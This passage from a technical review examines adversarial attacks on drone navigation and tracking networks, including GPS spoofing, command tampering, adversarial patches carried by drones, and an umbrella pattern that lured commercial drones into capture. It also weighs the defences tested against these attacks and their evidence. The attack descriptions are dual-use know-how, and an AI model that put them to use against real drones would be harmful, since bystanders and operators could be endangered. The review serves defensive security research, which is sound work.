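A changing bias is easier to detect than a constant one. In the June 2025 version of their article, Dash and colleagues give a simulation step of 0.004 seconds. If the history has one entry per step, 200 steps cover 0.8 seconds. In that time, a GPS drift of 1 metre per second moves the measured position 0.8 metres further than the measured velocity implies, so the student can tell that something is wrong. But it cannot tell from those 0.8 seconds whether the drift has added up to 5 metres or 15. The window would cover more time if the policy acted less often than the simulator updates, and an LSTM could carry information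 over from earlier windows, although Dash and colleagues describe a sliding window.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly when a history is sufficient for a linear system. The state follows $x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)}$, and the sensors report $y^{(t)} = Cx^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$, where the attacker can choose any errors $e^{(t)}$ for up to $q$ sensors. Someone who knows $A$ and $C$ can recover the state after $T$ steps if and only if, for every nonzero difference $z$ between two states,

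$$\bigl|\operatorname{supp}(Cz)\cup\operatorname{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\bigr| > 2q$$

The left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between the two states at some point in the $T$ steps. Any difference between states must change the readings of at least three sensors if one sensor is attacked, and at least five if two are attacked. On a drone whose only source of horizontal position is GPS, a difference in horizontal position alone changes only the GPS readings, so an attack on GPS can hide it.

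These conditions apply to a linear system, an attacker with unlimited power, and a defender with no prior knowledge. A drone is not linear, and if it had a correct position before the attack, it can estimate its later positions by integrating its measured velocity. The theorem still helps to explain why attacks on several sensors are harder to withstand and why a longer memory should help against GPS spoofing.

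This limit is less severe in the best-known successes of privileged training. Lee and colleagues' robots walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation, and completed four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 teachers, each for a different simulated quadcopter, and combined them into one student with 2,084 parameters. The student flew ten real quadcopters weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, and coped with wind and pokes from a tool. In both projects, the hidden information was a physical property, such as friction or thrust, that affects the vehicle's motion and so leaves traces in accurate sensor readings, whereas a spoofer tries to remove such traces.

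Other researchers change the teacher so that the student can imitate it. Mammadov and colleagues train the teacher's policy on a latent state that contains only information available in both the teacher's and the student's observations. They don't let rewards alter the encoders, because that would let the teacher's private information back in. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) instead reduces the teacher's reward when the student would act differently.

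Either approach could be useful against spoofing because a teacher that is given the bias does not need to look for it. In one of Mammadov and colleagues' tests, the teacher observes all the neighbouring squares of a grid and never needs to turn, while the student sees only three squares ahead and has to look around. A student drone might need to slow down or make a test manoeuvre to expose a false reading, but ARMOR's teacher would never demonstrate this.

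### Results on the attacks used in training

Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR on one simulated quadcopter. They compared it with RARL, which trains a policy against a second network that learns to make it fail, and with the Hybrid Recovery Policy (HRP), which combines a neural policy with a conventional controller. The table shows the share of successful missions and the average error in the affected quantity during the attack.

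| Attacked sensor | Simulated bias | HRP success | RARL success | ARMOR success | RARL error | ARMOR error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Drift of 1–20 m | 40% | 82% | 87% | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Gyroscope | Oscillation of 1–90° | 32% | 78% | 83% | 4° | 2.3° |
| Accelerometer | Oscillation of 0.5–1 m/s² | 30% | 80% | 83% | 0.02 m/s² | 0.01 m/s² |
| Magnetometer | Random error of 10–90° | 62% | 92% | 94% | 8.1° | 7.7° |
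| Optical flow | Random error of 0.1–0.5 m/s | 46% | 83% | 90% | 0.23 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

Dash and colleagues give ARMOR's average success rate as 88%, though the figures for the five sensors average 87.4%. RARL's average is 83%. There were no crashes with either policy. They don't report the number of test flights, which matters for a gap this small. With 100 flights per sensor, chance would typically produce a difference of about 5 points between two equally good policies, which is as large as the difference for GPS. ARMOR did better for all five sensors, so it probably has a small advantage. In the June 2025 version, they called the two methods comparable, which describes these results better than their later claim that ARMOR is more effective.

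A mission counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal, whereas the goal during training was a sphere with a radius of only 0.1 metres. The 5-metre limit is generous because some GPS biases are smaller than that. If the biases were spread evenly between 1 and 20 metres, about a fifth would be under 5 metres, and a drone that flew exactly to the false position would still succeed in those missions.

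The average GPS error of 0.1 metres suggests that ARMOR did much better than the limit required. However, that figure is hard to reconcile with biases of up to 20 metres, especially since RARL achieved it too. A policy that receives only the current readings cannot distinguish a shifted position from a real one. Some of the errors may not be in metres. The June 2025 version scales all states to the range from −1 to 1 and gives the undefended policy's deviation as more than 0.9, without a unit. But scaling would not explain HRP's GPS error of 6.2 metres, which is outside this range. Alternatively, some accurate position data may still have reached the policies during the attack. Until someone resolves this, the success rates are safer evidence than the 0.1 metres.

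The undefended policy, which had no encoder, crashed in every flight under GPS and gyroscope attacks. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between this policy and ARMOR to the encoders. But they show the undefended policy being trained only without attacks, so part of the difference may come from ARMOR's training with attacks. A fairer test would train a policy without encoders on the same attacks.

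ARMOR's other advantage is training speed. Under attack, RARL needed nearly 1.2 million simulation steps to reach a reward of about 2,100, while ARMOR's teacher needed fewer than 600,000 and the student converged about as quickly. It is unclear whether the student's steps are in addition to the teacher's. If they are, the total is about the same as RARL's, although supervised learning usually takes less computation per step than reinforcement learning. Without attacks, ARMOR and the undefended policy both reached a reward of about 2,200 after 500,000 steps, so the encoders did not noticeably worsen ordinary flight.

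### Slow drifts

Dash and colleagues also tested GPS biases that build up gradually. In some flights the bias grew at a constant rate, and in others it rose in small steps at regular intervals.

| Method | Success | Crashes | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRP | 58.5% | 22.0% | 9.1 m |
| RARL | 63.2% | 18.4% | 7.4 m |
| ARMOR | 80.7% | 0% | 3.2 m |

ARMOR's lead over RARL is 17.5 points here, compared with 5 points for the ordinary GPS attack, and it is the only method that never crashed. Dash and colleagues credit the student's sensor history, which lets the student detect a trend that no single reading shows. This explanation is reasonable, but ARMOR's error was also 32 times as large as in the ordinary GPS attack. A slow drift changes little within a short window, so a student with less than a second of history would be expected to have a larger error.

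The choice of success radius matters more in this test. ARMOR's average error is below 5 metres and RARL's is above it, so a 5-metre limit favours ARMOR. A 2-metre limit would probably lower ARMOR's success rate considerably. A drone flying between buildings might need that tighter limit, while 5 metres could be enough over an open field.

### Unseen attacks

The largest differences appeared when Dash and colleagues trained each method on attacks against one sensor and tested it on others without retraining.

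| Trained on | Tested on | RARL success | RARL crashes | ARMOR success | ARMOR crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

Differences of 50 to 65 points are far too large to be due to chance. Both the sensor and the bias pattern were new, since the GPS attacks drift and the gyroscope attacks oscillate. ARMOR may have succeeded because its student learned to discount readings that disagree with the rest of the history, which would help against both patterns. This is a guess, because Dash and colleagues did not examine what the encoder had learned.

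ARMOR still performed worse on unseen attacks than on familiar ones. Its success rate fell from 83% to 60% for the gyroscope and from 87% to 70% for GPS. Adding an attack on the accelerometer lowered the success rate by another 10 to 15 points. Dash and colleagues name such combined attacks as a limitation. They report results for these attacks only as unseen attacks, so training on combinations might improve the results.

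### What RARL's adversary attacked

How much these comparisons show depends on how the RARL policy was trained. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) originally let the adversary push on the robot's body but not change its sensor readings. A drone policy trained this way would be at an unfair disadvantage in a test against GPS spoofing.

Dash and colleagues instead describe RARL as a way to learn robustness to sensor perturbations, and their June 2025 version refers to an adversary that alters observations. They also list RARL policies trained only on GPS or only on gyroscope manipulations, which makes sense only if the adversary could change sensor readings. RARL's 83% success rate on familiar attacks also suggests this, because pushing on the drone's body would hardly have taught the policy to withstand false GPS data. They most likely kept RARL's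 alternating training and replaced the pushes with sensor biases.

Dash and colleagues do not specify how strong RARL's adversary was or whether its policy received a sensor history. If the policy received only the current readings, ARMOR's advantage could come from the history as much as from the privileged teacher. Training a policy with 200 steps of history on the same attacks, but without a teacher, would separate the two effects. Lee and colleagues tried the equivalent for their walking robot, and the network failed to learn to walk within a reasonable time. This supports using a teacher, but on a different task. ARMOR's code is public, so other researchers could run the missing comparison.

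### Commands altered after the policy

ARMOR protects the policy's input but cannot protect the commands the policy issues. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studied an attacker who exploits a memory error in the drone's software to overwrite commands before they reach the motors.

ASGARD keeps the teacher and student encoders and adds a small correcting network, the monitor, after the policy:

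$$\tilde a_t = M\bigl(l_t,\; a'_t,\; \hat s_{t+1}\bigr)$$

The monitor receives the latent state $l_t$, the possibly altered command $a'_t$, and $\hat s_{t+1}$, a prediction of the drone's next state under the original command. It outputs a corrected command $\tilde a_t$. In simulation, a teacher monitor learns to restore the original command from a mixture of altered and unaltered ones, and a student monitor learns to match it. The student encoder's history covers only 80 steps but includes past commands, so the encoder can compare the drone's movements with the commands that should have caused them.

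Salehi and Pattabiraman retrained ARMOR on the same command attacks and gave its teacher a description of them. The policy's commands are pitch, roll, thrust and a gain that scales the drone's speed. The table shows mission success, again with a 5-metre limit.

| Altered command | Bias range | Undefended policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | ±4 | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | ±1 | 19% | 23% | 94% |
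| Thrust | ±5 | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain | ±15 | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | ±1 each | 0% | 0% | 67% |

With one altered command, ARMOR completed about 50% of missions on average and ASGARD 95%. ARMOR's rate ranged from 23% for roll to 85% for gain. ARMOR's policy can partly compensate for a steady bias. If an attacker adds 0.3 to every pitch command, the policy can issue commands that are 0.3 lower, as long as it recognises the bias and the lower commands are within the allowed range. With all four commands altered, ARMOR crashed in every flight and ASGARD in 10%, even though most of the individual biases were smaller than in the other tests.

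ASGARD also outperformed ARMOR on altered commands that it had not seen in training. After training only on pitch attacks, it completed 77% of missions with other altered commands, compared with 49% for ARMOR. With training only on gain attacks, the figures were 74% and 31%. ASGARD's average success rate was therefore 1.6 times ARMOR's in the first case and 2.4 times in the second, although Salehi and Pattabiraman describe it as two to three times ARMOR's. When a bias on the roll command grew slowly, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR completed none.

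The monitor's position matters as much as its training. It receives the same latent state as the policy, so it could in principle recompute the original command and ignore the altered one, much like a second copy of the policy placed after the attack. But the corrected command also passes through the drone's memory on its way to the motors, and an attacker who overwrites it there bypasses the monitor. Salehi and Pattabiraman acknowledge that the monitor only shortens the time available for tampering. In their experiments, the attacker always altered the command before the monitor received it.

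ASGARD's threat model also excludes sensor spoofing, so the 95% figure applies to a drone with accurate readings. A false GPS position could distort the student's latent state, and the monitor would then base its corrections on a wrong estimate of the drone's situation.

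## From simulation to real flight

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on stored images or in simulators. How far the results carry over to real flight depends on which parts of the aircraft were real in the test and on how the false data reached the network. The table orders the usual kinds of test from least to most realistic.

| Kind of test | What is real | What is simulated or missing |
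|---|---|---|
| Stored images or recorded data | The recordings and the network | Any effect of the output on later images |
| Physics simulator | The network, whose commands now affect what it observes next | The aircraft, the sensors and usually the autopilot |
| Simulated autopilot | The flight code as well, including the Kalman filter | The aircraft, the sensors and the flight controller |
| Hardware in the loop | The flight controller as well | The aircraft and the sensors |
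| Indoor flight | The aircraft and its camera | Wind, daylight and usually GPS |
| Outdoor flight under attack | Everything, including the attacker's signal or object | Very little |

A flight test can use a simulated attack. If an experimenter adds a bias to the position inside the drone's computer, the motors and the wind are real, but the GPS receiver never processes a false signal. Such a flight may provide weaker evidence about spoofing than a simulation that includes the autopilot's filter.

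ARMOR, the flight policy trained with a privileged teacher, and its successor ASGARD were both tested in simulation, with transfer to real vehicles left to future work. Jung and colleagues used a simulated autopilot but never connected it to their navigation network.

### Patches carried by another drone

Physical tests of attacks on camera-guided drones have gone further. Most place a printed patch in the camera's view. The attacker needs no access to the drone's data but must find a pattern that works from many distances and angles.

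*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* describes an early example from 2022, in which Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked visual odometry, which estimates a vehicle's movement from successive camera images. They placed patches at fixed positions, in simulation and in real-world experiments, and severely distorted the estimated distance travelled. They also accounted for whole image sequences and different viewing angles.

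A fixed patch stops working once the drone has flown past it. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed mounting the patch on a second drone. Their target was PULP-Frontnet, a small network that runs on the Crazyflie, a miniature research drone. It takes a grey image of 160 by 96 pixels and estimates where a person is relative to the drone, which then flies so as to keep that person in view. The attacker chooses $K$ false positions $\bar p_k$ for the person and minimises

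$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C\in S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\|\bar p_k - f\bigl(\text{place}(C,P,T_k)\bigr)\bigr\|_2$$

$S$ is a set of training images, and $\text{place}(C,P,T_k)$ is image $C$ with the patch $P$ inserted at the size and position given by $T_k$. The attacker optimises both the patch and its placement, because a flying attacker can choose where the patch appears. Fine-tuning the placement separately, with random restarts, reduced the average error on stored test images by 42% compared with optimising the patch and placement together, but took about 30 times as long.

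The successor study tested the attack in real flight. The attacking drone carried a patch on each side and turned to show whichever was needed. The victim's task was to follow a person, while the attacker tried to make it follow a smooth curve extending half a metre to either side.

| In the victim's view | Average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Patch only | 0.47 m |
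| Person and patch | 0.34 m |

The patch did distract the victim from the person, but the distances are weak evidence of precise control. If the curve was a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would have been 0.32 metres away on average. The best result also came with the person in view, and the study attributes its low error partly to the path the person happened to walk. In the second half of that flight, the person drew the victim away from the patch. Drag on the patches kept the attacking drone slow.

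The study also illustrates a weakness of tests on stored images. The drone runs a version of the network quantised to integer weights. With one optimisation method, patches designed for the full-precision network had an average error of 0.192 on the integer version, compared with 0.048 for patches designed for it. A patch can therefore lose much of its effect when the deployed network differs slightly from the one the attacker studied. The flights included no defence.

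### An umbrella against commercial drones

The strongest physical evidence comes from *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which used an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern to attack drones that automatically follow a person. The tracking network draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the pattern makes the network draw a smaller box, the drone approaches as if the person had moved away.

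The geometry of a simple camera gives the distance at which the drone stops. A person of height $s_h$ at distance $d_0$ appears $f s_h/d_0$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length. An umbrella of width $s_u$ at distance $d$ appears $f s_u/d$ pixels wide, and the network draws its box around a fraction $r$ of that width. The drone advances until the box has regained its original size:

$$\frac{f s_u r}{d} = \frac{f s_h}{d_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = r\,\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,d_0$$

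If the person is 1.7 metres tall, the umbrella is 1.2 metres wide, the drone starts 10 metres away and $r = 0.5$, the drone stops at about 3.5 metres. Xie and colleagues define their shrink rate as a ratio of areas but use it as a ratio of lengths in this derivation. A box with half the umbrella's area has sides 71% as long, so the drone would stop at 5 metres.

To pull the drone all the way in, the pattern has to produce an ever smaller fraction as the drone approaches, so Xie and colleagues optimised it on simulated views from a series of decreasing distances. They tested the result on a drone they had built, using four tracking networks whose parameters they knew. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. The drone came within half a metre in every trial with the progressive pattern, which was tested on two of the networks, and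 in no trial with the simpler pattern, which was tested on all four.

They also report success rates of 100% for pulling the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun. This figure means less because the seven starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began within that range.

Xie and colleagues then attacked three commercial drones in flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without knowing the drones' tracking networks. Their demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed. In one flight, the Mini 4 Pro moved towards the attacker at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. An ordinary black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, and a pattern with similar colours, designed for a different tracker, also failed. The attack therefore depended on the pattern's design rather than on its colours or on the umbrella hiding the person.

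In this attack, the progressive pattern worked best on a known network, but the simpler pattern, part of which resembled a standing person, transferred better. Against networks they were not designed for, the simpler pattern scored 13.1% on average and the progressive one 4.0%. These scores average over many thresholds for box size and confidence, so a low score can still correspond to a dangerous approach.

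#### Three defences against the umbrella

Xie and colleagues tested three existing defences that look for inconsistencies in the drone's perception. PercepGuard checks whether the bounding box has moved and changed shape like a pedestrian's over the last ten frames. VOGUES compares the box with the outputs of a separate object detector and a network that estimates body pose. VisionGuard checks whether the drone's own movements are plausible.

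| Defence | Alarms, no attack | Alarms, ordinary attack | Alarms, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted attack optimised the pattern either to produce a box with human proportions or to deceive the detector and pose network as well. This made PercepGuard almost useless. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but an ordinary umbrella triggered it 66.3% of the time, so its alarms would be hard to act on.

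One test ran VisionGuard with PX4's real flight code in the Gazebo simulator. VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting tried, including settings that caused false alarms during normal tracking. The test used only one attacked sequence of about 13 seconds. The other two defences were tested on stored video.

None of the three is adversarial training or distillation. An adversarially trained tracker might resist the umbrella better, but training on small changes to every pixel would prepare it poorly for this attack, as with object detectors attacked with patches.

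### Defences tested on real vehicles

In *A Joint Secure Mechanism of Multi-task Learning For A UAV Team*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested a defence on three DJI Tello drones flying a circle with a radius of 5 metres. A laptop on the ground sent each drone its next target position and received its position, speed and attitude in return. The attack software altered the data in both directions.

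The defending network runs on the laptop. Convolutional layers compare the drones with one another, and an LSTM detects patterns over time. The network estimates which drones are under attack and whether the attacker has altered the commands or the status data, then calculates a corrected command. In simulation, it reduced the area between the intended and actual paths by an average of 65.64% compared with an earlier compensation method. Zeng and colleagues plot the paths from the real flight but don't report a measured error or success rate, so the flight shows that the system works on real drones without showing how reliably.

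It is also weak evidence about sensor spoofing. Zeng and colleagues count compromised onboard sensors among the attacks on status data. If the network finds only such an attack, the system takes no action, on the assumption that the drone is still following its intended path. That assumption holds if someone has altered the data on its way to the laptop. But if the drone's GPS receiver is spoofed, its own controllers use the false position and it flies off course, and this system would not correct it.

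A second defence cleans camera frames before a tracking network processes them. Jia, Li and Yuan, in *A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*, trained a reconstruction network to turn attacked frames back into clean ones. On three sets of recorded drone videos, it restored the tracker's precision to an average of 97.4% of its original level. Precision is the share of frames in which the predicted centre of the object is within 20 pixels of the true centre. The same two attacks were used in training and testing, so the results do not show how well the method works against other attacks.

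*A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, the follow-up by Jia, Li and colleagues, also trains the reconstruction network to restore the tracker's internal features. Against an attack that distorts those features, this raised one tracker's precision from about 84% to 93% of its original level. The researchers chose reconstruction over adversarial training because adversarial training requires more computation and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

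Jia and colleagues also ran the method on a drone's onboard computer in two real-world tests, tracking a runner and a scooter rider. Software added the perturbations to the camera frames. Under attack, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes fell to zero, and the defence brought it back close to the original level. The defence also slowed tracking from 40 to 12 frames per second, or from 25 to 83 milliseconds per frame. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels about 0.6 metres in the extra 58 milliseconds. The tests measured the boxes rather than the drone's path, so they do not show whether the slower tracker could still steer the drone safely. They also used an existing attack, whereas a white-box attacker could compute perturbations through the reconstruction network and the tracker together.

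In at least one study, *Robust and transferable end-to-end navigation against disturbances and external attacks* (2024), Zhang, Nair and colleagues tested adversarial training in the real world. They began with accidents involving self-driving cars, reproduced similar disturbances in sensor data and trained a navigation network on them. They evaluated the training in a self-driving simulator and then in the real world with a lightweight network that combines data from several kinds of sensor. Given the focus on self-driving cars, the test vehicle was most likely a ground vehicle, so the study provides little evidence of how such training works on a drone.

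The next table places the defence studies on the scale of realism.

| Defence | Most realistic test | How the attack reached the system |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and distillation of DroNet (Tian and colleagues) | Stored images | Pixels changed in software |
| The same defences for car steering (Deng and colleagues) | Stored images | Pixels changed in software |
| Ca-PAT for compressed networks (Li, Fan and colleagues) | Stored images | Pixels changed in software |
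| Aerial car detector (Wang and colleagues) | Stored images | Patches added in software, and printed patches |
| DPAD (Xu and colleagues) | Recorded flight data | Measurements changed in software |
| First frame-cleaning method (Jia and colleagues) | Stored video | Pixels changed in software |
| PercepGuard and VOGUES, tested by Xie and colleagues | Stored video | Umbrella pattern added in software |
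| Glider controller (Kessler and colleagues) | Simulated motion | State numbers changed |
| Traffic separation policy (Zongo and colleagues) | Simplified traffic simulator | False positions |
| Curriculum and switching policies (Panda and colleagues) | Simplified flight simulator | False positions and other observations |
| Attack detector (Hickling and colleagues) | Physics simulator | Depth images changed |
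| FortiSky (Wan and colleagues) | Physics simulator | Bits flipped in the weights |
| ARMOR flight policy (Dash and colleagues) | Physics simulator | Bias added to sensor readings |
| ASGARD (Salehi and Pattabiraman) | Physics simulator | Commands changed |
| VisionGuard, tested by Xie and colleagues | Simulated autopilot | Effect of the umbrella simulated |
| Adversarially trained navigation (Zhang, Nair and colleagues) | Real vehicle, probably on the ground | Simulated disturbances in sensor data |
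| Second frame-cleaning method (Jia and colleagues) | Real-world test on a drone platform | Pixels changed in software |
| Drone team protection (Zeng and colleagues) | Real flight of three drones | Commands and status data changed in software |

No study in the table used hardware in the loop. In both tests on real drones, the attack was a change made in software, and neither defence was adversarial training or distillation.

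### What simulators leave out

The difference between simulated and real drone flight can be small. In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) flew a Crazyflie along the same paths in reality and in four simulators, with the same position controller. On a slow circle lasting 9 seconds, the simulated and real positions differed by 2 to 10 centimetres, depending on the simulator. On a circle flown in 3.5 seconds, the difference was 6 centimetres in the best simulator and 23 in the worst that completed the test.

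The simulator that ran the drone's actual firmware had the largest error on the slow circle and crashed too often on the fast one to be scored. Running the real flight code therefore does not guarantee realistic motion. Still, errors of a few centimetres are tiny compared with the 5-metre success radius used for ARMOR and ASGARD, so inaccurate physics is probably a smaller problem for those results than unrealistic sensors and attacks.

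A real camera blurs the image when the drone turns. A camera with an 80-degree field of view and 200 pixels across covers 0.4 degrees per pixel. If the drone turns at 45 degrees per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, each point smears across about two pixels, which can erase a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. The camera also adjusts its exposure to the light, which can change image brightness by far more than the half-percent shift in the published examples of the FNA attack on DroNet.

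An attacker can avoid both effects by altering the digital frame after the camera records it. A printed pattern has to overcome them, which is one reason physical patches are large and conspicuous. Blur can also hurt the defence, as it did for Wang and colleagues' car detector.

Spoofing GPS in a simulator usually means changing a number. A real receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites, so an attacker has to make it follow a consistent set of false signals. This can fail, as it did in Kim and colleagues' outdoor test. If the receiver loses its lock or reports poor signal quality, the autopilot may stop using it. Even if the receiver accepts the signals, the Kalman filter may reject a position that moves too fast. Simulations that don't model the receiver or the filter can therefore make spoofing look easier than it is. They can also make it look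 less harmful, because they leave out the errors that a false GPS reading causes in the filter's estimates of velocity and attitude.

Delays and wind complicate both attack and defence. A real system needs time to read the camera, run the network and send a command, so each command responds to a slightly outdated image. Wind pushes the drone off course much as a false command or a small sensor bias would. A detector tuned in still air may give false alarms outdoors, and raising its threshold to prevent them lets an attacker do more without being detected.

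### Transfer without an attacker

Recent flight policies have coped with many of these differences when not under attack. In *GaussFly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in photorealistic reconstructions of real rooms, built from video. They first trained an image encoder to produce similar features for two differently altered versions of the same image, so that changes in brightness or colour would have little effect on the policy. The policy then flew a DJI Tello without further training.

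The drone reached its goal in 80% of 20 flights in the room used for training and in 65% of 20 flights in a room it had not trained in. In the simulated version of the second room, the success rate had been 84%. With 20 flights, the 65% rate has a standard error of about 11 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. An external positioning system supplied the drone's location throughout, and the reconstructed rooms had fixed lighting, which Zhang, Li and colleagues name as a limitation.

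Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a larger difference between the simulated and real drones in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on a simulated drone of about 0.75 kilograms and flew it outdoors on one weighing more than 7 kilograms. The policy takes a depth image and the estimated position of the goal, and outputs velocity commands that the drone's built-in controller follows. During training, they added 2% noise to the position, 5% noise to the drone's movement, image blur and a delay. They also varied the simulated drone's mass by up to 10% and penalised jerky commands, which are harder for an unfamiliar drone to follow.

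All 24 main trials succeeded, with crosswinds of up to 14 kilometres per hour. The drone estimated its position from its stereo camera and inertial sensors in 18 trials and used satellite positioning in the other six. Twenty-four successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

Dutta and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the drone stopped within a metre of the goal according to its own positioning device, so a spoofed drone could stop 20 metres away and still count as a success. With the camera-based estimate, which drifted by up to 3 metres, the drone stopped an average of 2.27 metres from the goal, compared with 0.81 metres with satellite positioning.

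The added noise also differs from an attack in the direction of its errors. At 25 metres from the goal, 2% noise is about half a metre. If the errors are independent, averaging them over the 100 or so steps of one flight reduces the typical error to about 5 centimetres, but averaging does not reduce a half-metre error that always points the same way. A spoofed position drifting at 1 metre per second, about the rate that PX4 accepted in simulation, would be 9 metres off by the end of a nine-second flight.

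The drift in the camera-based estimate was closer to a spoofing attack because it built up over the flight, and the policy still avoided every obstacle. This suggests that a drone with a working depth camera can tolerate some position error. But no attacker was directing the drift to push the drone towards an obstacle. In Jung and colleagues' simulation, drift in a chosen direction made the drone collide even though the depth images were also accurate.

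GaussFly's image encoder learned to ignore random changes in colour and brightness, but an attacker with access to the network would search for the change the encoder handles worst. A useful defence must transfer to real flight, but successful transfer does not measure resistance to an attacker.

### A field trial

A convincing trial would fly defended and undefended networks on the same drone and attack each one. The networks should have the same architecture and amount of training. A vision network should be tested in at least four versions: one with ordinary training, one trained on random noise, one trained against fresh adversarial perturbations and one distilled. A flight policy like ARMOR would also need a version trained on the same attacks without a teacher. Several independently trained copies of each network would show how much the results depend on chance in training.

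Each network would fly under four conditions.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No attack | What the defence costs in ordinary flight |
| Random errors of the same size | Resistance to noise |
| Attack designed for the undefended network | Protection against an attacker who does not adapt |
| Attack redesigned for each defended network | Protection against an attacker who does |

The last condition matters most, because PercepGuard, defensive distillation of classifiers and many other defences looked effective until someone adapted the attack to them. For a camera-guided drone, the attack could be a new printed patch for each network. For a policy that uses GPS, it could be a gradual drift towards an obstacle, at the fastest rate the autopilot accepts.

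The experimenters would have to measure the drone's true position with equipment the attack cannot affect, such as motion-capture cameras indoors or a surveying instrument outdoors. The main results should be collisions and the largest distance from the planned path. The time taken also matters, because a policy could avoid collisions by hardly moving. Recording the Kalman filter's test ratios would show whether an attack failed because the network withstood it or because the autopilot had already rejected the false data.

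Smaller effects take more flights to detect. Experimenters would need about 55 flights per network to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 50% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. A small research team could manage that with soft obstacles and a safety net. Confirming the 5-point gap between ARMOR and RARL under the simulated GPS attack would take about 820 flights per network. A field trial is therefore better suited to testing claims of large effects, such as ARMOR's advantage on unseen attacks.

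Testing patches outdoors requires no radio transmission, so the main legal constraints are the ordinary rules for flying drones and protecting bystanders. GPS spoofing is more tightly restricted. In the United States, the Communications Act requires authorisation for radio transmissions and forbids deliberate interference with government signals such as GPS, and many other countries have similar rules. A signal strong enough to deceive a drone 50 metres away can also reach nearby phones, vehicles and aircraft.

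Researchers can avoid open transmission by feeding the false signal through a cable into the receiver's antenna socket. On a test bench, this would add a real receiver to a hardware-in-the-loop test. The method could also work in free flight with a small shielded signal generator on board, although it would not test whether an attacker can overpower the real satellite signals from a distance. That test requires a shielded hall or an outdoor range where the authorities have approved the transmission.
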